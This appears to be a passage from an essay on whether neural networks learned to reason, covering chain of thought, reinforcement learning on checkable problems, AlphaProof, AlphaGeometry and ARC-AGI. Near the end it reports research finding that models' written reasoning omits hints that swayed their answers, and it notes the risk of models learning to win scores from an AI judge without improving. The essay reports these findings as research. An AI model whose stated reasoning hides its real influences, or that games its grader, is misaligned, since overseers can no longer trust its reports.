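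Dong and colleagues argue that learning stops at 100% accuracy, so a system with perfect answers and bad explanations cannot improve. But gradient descent lowers the loss, which usually stays above zero after every answer is right, so learning can continue. Developers can also train a model on its explanations.

The argument also depends on a strict definition of reasoning at the "symbolic level", which requires a system to correctly judge every valid syllogism and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including on inputs unlike its training data. This standard is sensible for software that must never be wrong, but no finite test could show that a trained network meets it, so even a perfect score would not count as success. People don't meet it either, since they often accept an invalid argument when its conclusion sounds true.

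The study shows that high accuracy does not guarantee correct reasoning, but its premises do not fully support its claim that data can never be enough. Dong and colleagues propose a network that needs no training data. It represents each term as a sphere and tries to arrange the spheres to fit the statements, which amounts to building the logic into the design.

### Network, training data or test

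Networks can use shortcuts to solve tests that seem to require reasoning. Funke and colleagues made pictures in which one line, surrounded by distracting lines, either formed a closed outline or stayed open. People are thought to solve this by following the whole line. A ResNet-50 scored 99.95%, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the line width or colour changed. A network that saw only 33 × 33 pixel patches still scored close to 90%, because open outlines sometimes had a loose end on a short line, while the distracting lines were all long.

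Sheng Hu and colleagues found a worse fault in RAVEN, a rival set of picture matrices from 2019. Its designers had made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large dark square, the wrong ones include a large dark circle, a small dark square and a large pale square. Most of the answers are then large, most are dark and most are square, so a network can find the right one from the answers alone.

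Same-or-different is the test on which researchers have best separated the network's design from its training. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. Trained from random weights on squiggles, both stayed at chance. The researchers then started both from CLIP's weights, trained them further on one kind of picture and tested them on that kind and on three others:

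| Trained further on | ResNet-50, same kind | ResNet-50, other kinds | Transformer, same kind | Transformer, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squiggles | 97.7% | 83.9% | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 97.4% | 88.9% | 99.4% | 82.0% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 98.1% | 76.7% | 100% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of objects | 97.3% | 67.6% | 100% | 72.6% |

On other kinds of pictures, changing the network moved the score by at most 14 points, and the transformer wasn't always ahead. Changing the training pictures moved the transformer's score by 29 points. Squiggles have no colour or texture, so the network has to compare shapes, whereas with photographs it can compare colours instead. The best result was not entirely reliable, since one training run in five did substantially worse.

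Gupta and colleagues kept both the network and the data fixed and changed only the training procedure. They used the same small designs as Kim and colleagues, with ten kinds of shape. Ordinary training left them at chance on nearly every kind. Meta-learning trains the starting weights θ so that a network learns each new task quickly. Ordinary training minimises the total loss Σ L(θ) over the tasks, and their method minimises

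Σ L(θ − α∇L(θ))

which is the loss after one small step of learning on each task. The network practises on four to ten labelled pictures of one kind of shape, and the program then scores it on new ones. A network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on the kinds it had trained on. On kinds left out of training it scored about 95% in seven cases out of ten, and above chance in the other three. The comparison is slightly generous, because this network can practise on a few examples of a new shape before being scored. Still, the convolutional design that had seemed unable to learn sameness could represent it all along.

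A similar change of training helped with commands. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, and its error rate on SCAN's "jump" and "around right" splits fell below 1%, though it still failed on commands longer than those in training. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had overcome that failure in 2022 with a large language model, which got at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the one with longer commands, after seeing only 14 examples. Their prompt showed the model how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve those in order, so people had supplied part of the method.

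## How learned reasoning arrived, and what it owed to the 2010s systems

The language model that mastered SCAN from 14 examples had been trained to predict text and computer code, and never on SCAN. The strongest reasoning systems of 2026 began the same way and were then trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. Two other systems drew more directly on earlier work in Go and symbolic AI. AlphaProof searched for proofs much as AlphaZero had searched for moves, and AlphaGeometry combined a language model with hand-written geometry software.

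### Predicting the next word

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of the word that came next, so nobody has to label the text. In 2020 OpenAI used this method to train GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 could often do a task it had no special training for, such as unscrambling words, if its input began with a few examples.

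Each layer of a transformer turns every word into three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of the current word with the keys of that word and all earlier ones, and mixes their values accordingly:

output = Σ softmax(q · k / √d) v

Here d is the length of each key. Suppose there are only two words to compare, and their scores after the division are 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first word's value. The learned parameters that produce q, k and v are the same at every position, as in a convolutional filter, but the words being compared can be any distance apart.

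In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a way that transformers learn to use attention to continue repeated patterns. Suppose the text is "Glim Torb sat down. Later Glim", with two made-up names. One layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Torb" is marked as coming after "Glim". In a later layer, the query of the second "Glim" matches that record, and the model raises the probability that "Torb" comes next. This works even on random strings of words, so the model has learned a general rule, which nobody wrote, and applies it to whatever words fill the slots. The researchers could trace the rule in full only in small models, and their evidence for large ones was more indirect.

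The small networks that Marcus trained to copy binary numbers in 1997 could not have learned such a rule, because each digit had its own weights. Attention gives a network a general way to compare and copy. A defender of symbolic approaches could fairly say that attention's designers had built in some of what Marcus asked for, though training determined what to compare.

### Writing out intermediate steps

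A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes. If it has to answer 47 × 86 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication in a single pass through its layers. If it can first write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step gets its own pass, and the model can read the earlier results before adding them to get 4,042.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each of a set of school word problems. Their largest model, with 540 billion weights, got 57% right, compared with 18% when the examples showed only the answers. Small models gained little or nothing. The technique became known as chain of thought, and it didn't change the models' weights.

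### Practising on checkable problems

The next step was to train models on their own written reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics contest, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said little about the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own the following January. DeepSeek's model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights θ by roughly

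Δθ ∝ Σ a · ∂ log p(attempt) / ∂θ

where a is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Problems that the model always or never solves teach it nothing.

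DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with nearly the same update that AlphaGo's policy network used in self-play, but rewarded correct answers instead of won games. The starting model had only learned to predict text, and this training raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and start again when an approach failed, though no one had shown it how.

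DeepSeek's researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the other main part of AlphaGo, but gave up on it because a piece of text can continue in far too many ways and they could not train a value network to judge unfinished answers reliably.

The improvement extended to problems in unfamiliar wording. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati had written that nothing in how language models work suggested "any type of principled reasoning". His group tests models on a puzzle about stacking blocks and on a disguised version that replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones. In 2024 the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles, and none solved 5% of the disguised ones. An early version of o1 solved 97.8% and 52.8%. A program applying the rules would have scored the same on both versions,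 so o1 still relied partly on familiar words, though it could often solve the puzzles without them.

### AlphaProof step by step

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Here is a small Lean proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
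  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first of these commands, which are called tactics, splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and p. The other two prove q and p from the second and first halves of the assumption h. After each tactic, Lean either reports what remains to be proved or rejects the step. Proving a theorem therefore resembles a game in which the goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and having no goals left is a win.

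Too few theorems existed in Lean to train AlphaProof on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the researchers fine-tuned a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated about a million problems, producing 80 million formal statements according to Nature Asia, the press office in Asia of the journal *Nature*. A bad translation did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

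AlphaProof's network is a transformer trained first on code and mathematical text, then on human-written Lean proofs. Given the current goals, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed to finish the proof. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's explores the suggestions. The search needs one change, described in *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by the DeepMind researcher Julian Schrittwieser. When a tactic splits a goal, every part must be proved, so the search scores the position by its hardest part. If the two parts look 3 and 7 steps from the end, the position counts as 7 steps away. Averaging could make a position look manageable even when one part is nearly impossible to prove.

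AlphaProof trains on each of its proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts, as AlphaGo Zero trained on the games it played against itself. AlphaProof has no opponent, so its training problems have to provide the range of difficulty that self-play provided in Go.

The program kept training on the hardest problems during the contest. It generated variations of each one, such as special cases and weaker claims, and learned from those it could prove until it could prove the original.

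AlphaProof solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

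Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the solutions, was impressed that a program could produce a construction that was far from obvious. Lemmata's essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* was less enthusiastic. It argued that anything people would call creative was still out of reach, but that a checker might make the method easy to scale up. When DeepMind's researchers published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, they too acknowledged that it had trouble with some other kinds of hard problem.

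### AlphaGeometry's division of labour

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google published in January 2024, combines a language model with a hand-written symbolic engine. The engine derives everything it can, such as equal angles and similar triangles, from the given facts. If it doesn't reach a proof, the language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

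This helps, for example, in proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates two triangles, ABD and ACD, with the same three side lengths, so their angles match. The engine can carry out every step of this proof except introducing D.

Trinh and colleagues used no human proofs to teach the model to add points. A program drew random diagrams, and the engine derived all the facts it could about each. The program then picked one fact and traced back the steps that led to it. If those steps needed a point that the fact itself did not mention, that point counted as an added point, and the model learned from the example. This produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of them with added points.

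On 30 olympiad geometry problems, the researchers measured how much each part contributed:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for suggesting points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved nearly half the problems without learning, and adding the learned model solved more of the rest than adding the best hand-written rules did. Shiven Sinha and colleagues soon found that an algebraic method from the 1970s solved 15 problems, where Trinh's team had credited it with 10, and that adding it to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. The successor to AlphaGeometry that competed in 2024 solved its olympiad problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal translation.

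### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

A year later, general language models overtook both specialised systems. At the 2025 olympiad, models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or a geometry engine, and kept to the contestants' time limits.

Progress was just as quick on FrontierMath, a set of problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest section, was about 5% when Epoch launched that section in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the section saturated.

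FrontierMath problems are graded only on their final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer through a bad argument. GPT-5 did this on some of the syllogisms Dong and colleagues gave it. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described the science as far from settled.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of a function governing how the prime numbers are spread out all lie on a single line, apart from a set that is easy to describe. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

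Every step of that argument follows from the ones before, whatever went on inside Claude. The result does not show how much of the reasoning was the model's own. According to the account Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### ARC-AGI

Chollet published a test, now part of a series called ARC-AGI, alongside the 2019 essay that defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids that follow the same unstated rule, such as "recolour the largest shape". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Practice should help little, since every puzzle has its own rule.

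GPT-3 scored 0% on François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when allowed 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a real advance in handling new tasks. o3 scored only about 3% on a harder second version, released in March 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on it the following February, compared with about 60% for the average person who tried it.

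The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. It is close to the test Marcus had asked for in 2018, in which one trained system faces many unfamiliar games. At launch, people could finish the games without training, but leading models scored below 1% on a scale that rewards using as few moves as people do. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the launch scores describe only the models available in spring 2026. Near-zero scores lasted about four years on the first version and less than one year on the second.

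### What carried over from the 2010s

| Feature of the 2010s systems | Reasoning language models | AlphaProof | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on GPUs or similar chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residual connections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from its own successes and failures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search with a learned value | Not in DeepSeek's method | Yes | No |
| Convolution | No | No | No |
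| Photographs with human-chosen categories | No | No | No |

The most direct inheritance from the 2010s vision systems is the residual connection. Every transformer layer uses residual connections, and GPT-3 stacks 96 such layers. Without these connections, networks that deep would probably be hard to train, as Microsoft's deep plain networks were.

Hardware mattered as much. Plaat recalls that games researchers considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate until GPUs made DQN possible in 2013, and that many persistent students' failed projects had seemed to confirm this. Training GPT-3 took more than half a million times as much computation as training AlexNet. AlexNet gave people a reason to spend money on that scale by showing that a large network with enough data could beat systems based on decades of careful design. Some of the same people applied that lesson to later systems. Ilya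 Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet and first AlphaGo papers, and was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3.

Go's influence is easier to overstate. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) takes AlphaGo's move 37 as the sign that the techniques for real scientific problems had arrived. This is fair for AlphaProof, which uses AlphaZero's search and training loop. Reasoning language models are less closely connected to the Go programs. Like AlphaGo, they first imitate people and then learn from results, but they have no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples. Some of what they share with Go programs is much older than either. Ronald Williams published the rule for reinforcing successful actions in 1992, and Plaat traces the pairing of search with an evaluation of positions to a paper Alan Turing wrote in 1952.

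Convolution contributed almost nothing to reasoning in text. Its main assumption is that neighbouring items matter most, but the last line of an argument may depend on its first. Transformers displaced recurrent networks after 2017, though recurrence may be returning in a new form. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a term that usually means passing a model's internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word.

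### Whether the new systems are hybrids

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, thinks language models lack the half of AlphaGo that did the reasoning. Graepel made the case in *MIT Technology Review* in the autumn of 2026, and 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, sets out the argument and the quarrel that followed. AlphaGo played move 37 because its search found out how good the move was, not because its policy network favoured it. A language model's chain of thought, by contrast, is more output from the same word-predicting network, with no separate procedure to test it. Graepel lists three consequences:

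1. The model keeps no explicit record of which hypotheses it is considering and how confident it is in each.
2. Its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge are mixed together in the weights.
3. The reasoning it writes down may not be how it reached the answer.

There is good experimental evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's model 39%. Techniques such as recurrent depth would move still more of the computation out of the written reasoning.

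David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, objected that all three complaints also apply to people, and asked whether he himself could reason by this standard. Graepel answered that people reason badly unaided, much better with pen and paper, and best when they strictly follow the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that giving language models similar tools should then be enough. Duvenaud's argument is stronger, since Graepel's answer replaces a claim about what language models are with one about what tools they need.

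Graepel also has a company to promote. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, reports that the London firm he founded after leaving DeepMind wants AI to keep an explicit record of its beliefs, with a separate judge that accepts a claim only if the evidence supports it. The system would choose whichever step it expects to remove the most uncertainty. If a machine has one of four equally likely faults, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A test that separates two faults from the other two removes 1 bit, while a test for one particular fault removes only about 0.81 bits on average, so the first test is better. The firm's white paper claims there are important problems that "no amount of scaling can solve". No published results from the system support this claim yet.

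The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun praised the article, adding that real reasoning must involve search, which language models cannot do. Whether they can depends on what counts as search. A model that writes out one approach, reaches a contradiction and tries another is searching, though without a tree or a stored value for each branch. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI, Chollet guessed that it was running something like AlphaZero's search, and an OpenAI researcher replied that it was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

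The hybrid reading, which Marcus applied to AlphaGo, has a second and better argument in proof checkers. Lean is a symbolic program through and through. How much it supports the reading depends on how much of the reasoning the symbolic part did:

| System | What people wrote by hand | What the learned part did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | An engine that finds most of each proof | Suggested extra points |
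| AlphaProof | Lean's rules and tactics, and the tree search | Chose the tactics and judged progress |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | Lean, which checked the steps | Found much of the proof, with Alpöge |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | No symbolic tool | Found and wrote the proofs |

AlphaGeometry is a hybrid by any definition, and DeepMind calls it one. AlphaProof is a hybrid in the same way AlphaGo was, though some Lean tactics contain substantial hand-written automation that can finish a small goal unaided. The olympiad models of 2025 were not hybrids, since they found and wrote their proofs without any symbolic tool. The Riemann hypothesis proof falls in between. Lean checked whether each step was valid, and its tactics can fill in small steps. But Claude and Alpöge came up with the argument, and checking a proof in Lean does not by itself make a system hybrid.

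Answer checkers mattered a great deal during training, even for models that work without them, because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell good answers from bad. Symbolic programs now serve more to check learned reasoning than as part of it. This partly supports Marcus's camp, but Marcus recommended going further and combining reasoning engines with networks.

### Where no checker exists

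In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The training method makes such a gap likely, because a model can attempt a contest problem thousands of times and learn from each mark, but nobody can mark a business strategy or a treatment plan that quickly. Developers who use another model as the judge risk training the first model to get high scores from the judge without giving better answers.

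The three authors call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they think people and institutions will determine how quickly it has effects. The favoured category of verifiable tasks is also very large, since it includes most of mathematics and much of programming.

Graepel made the same point to a critic who called the debate redundant, asking whether language models were reliable where no one could verify them, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one choose their medical treatment. The critic conceded "not yet" but blamed the present training methods, not the design of the networks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seven weeks later did not settle the disagreement, because mathematical proofs can be verified.

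A separate complaint is that models are uneven within a single field. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks why a model can answer a question perfectly and then struggle when the question is reworded. A person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks, but this often isn't true of these models.

Sceptics have sometimes pushed such findings too far. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) rests on a study in which Apple researchers asked reasoning models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of discs between pegs one at a time. The puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, and the models broke down at around eight to ten discs. Critics pointed out that the researchers had required the models to write out every move. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves,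 which is more text than the models could produce, but the models could write a short program that prints the moves when asked for one. This explains the failures on the tallest towers, but not those at ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves. A person would probably also make a mistake in a list that long.

In another study from that summer, reported on Slashdot, researchers described the gains from chain of thought as "largely a brittle mirage". They had trained very small models on letter-shifting puzzles, which let them control exactly what was new in each test. The models failed when the pattern changed, but results from such small networks are weak evidence about models millions of times larger.

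### The predictions scored

| Prediction | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015: reasoning will come from new ways of computing with large vectors | Transformers, then reinforcement on checkable problems | Right |
| Ng, 2016: AI can automate mental tasks that take a person under a second | Models write proofs that would take people years, yet in 2025 they miscounted the stripes on an altered logo | Poor guide to what is hard |
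| Hanson, 2017: general AI will combine many specialised parts from many firms | One design handles language, code and mathematics, though several firms are close together | Wrong on parts, right on firms |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: a few deep improvements in design will matter most | The same evidence | Right on design, and no single project has pulled away |
| Marcus, 2018: deep learning must be joined to symbolic operations | Proof checkers help to train and test models, but olympiad gold came without them | Half right |
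| Marcus, 2018: networks generalise between their training examples but not beyond | Models solve new research problems, but disguised puzzles and rings of Go stones still exposed failures | Too strong |
| Sutton, 2019: learning and search will beat built-in knowledge as computing grows | Learning did. Explicit tree search was important for AlphaProof but not for language models | Mostly right |
| Bengio, 2019: deep learning can grow into deliberate reasoning without symbolic tools | Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, 2025 | Right for mathematics |
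| Kambhampati, 2023: nothing suggests that language models can reason in a principled way | A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Overtaken |
| Pearl, 2018: learning without causal models cannot reach human-level AI | No test that both sides accept | Open |
| Graepel, 2026: scaling will not produce reasoning that people can audit | Models write checkable proofs, but their chains of thought are still unreliable records | Open |

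The sceptics usually described the systems of their time accurately. Marcus was right about the image classifiers of 2018, and Kambhampati about the language models of 2023. They went wrong when they concluded that training could never fix the faults they saw. The advocates were better forecasters, partly because their predictions were less specific. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton predicted "new paradigms" without naming one, so almost any success would have fitted their prediction.
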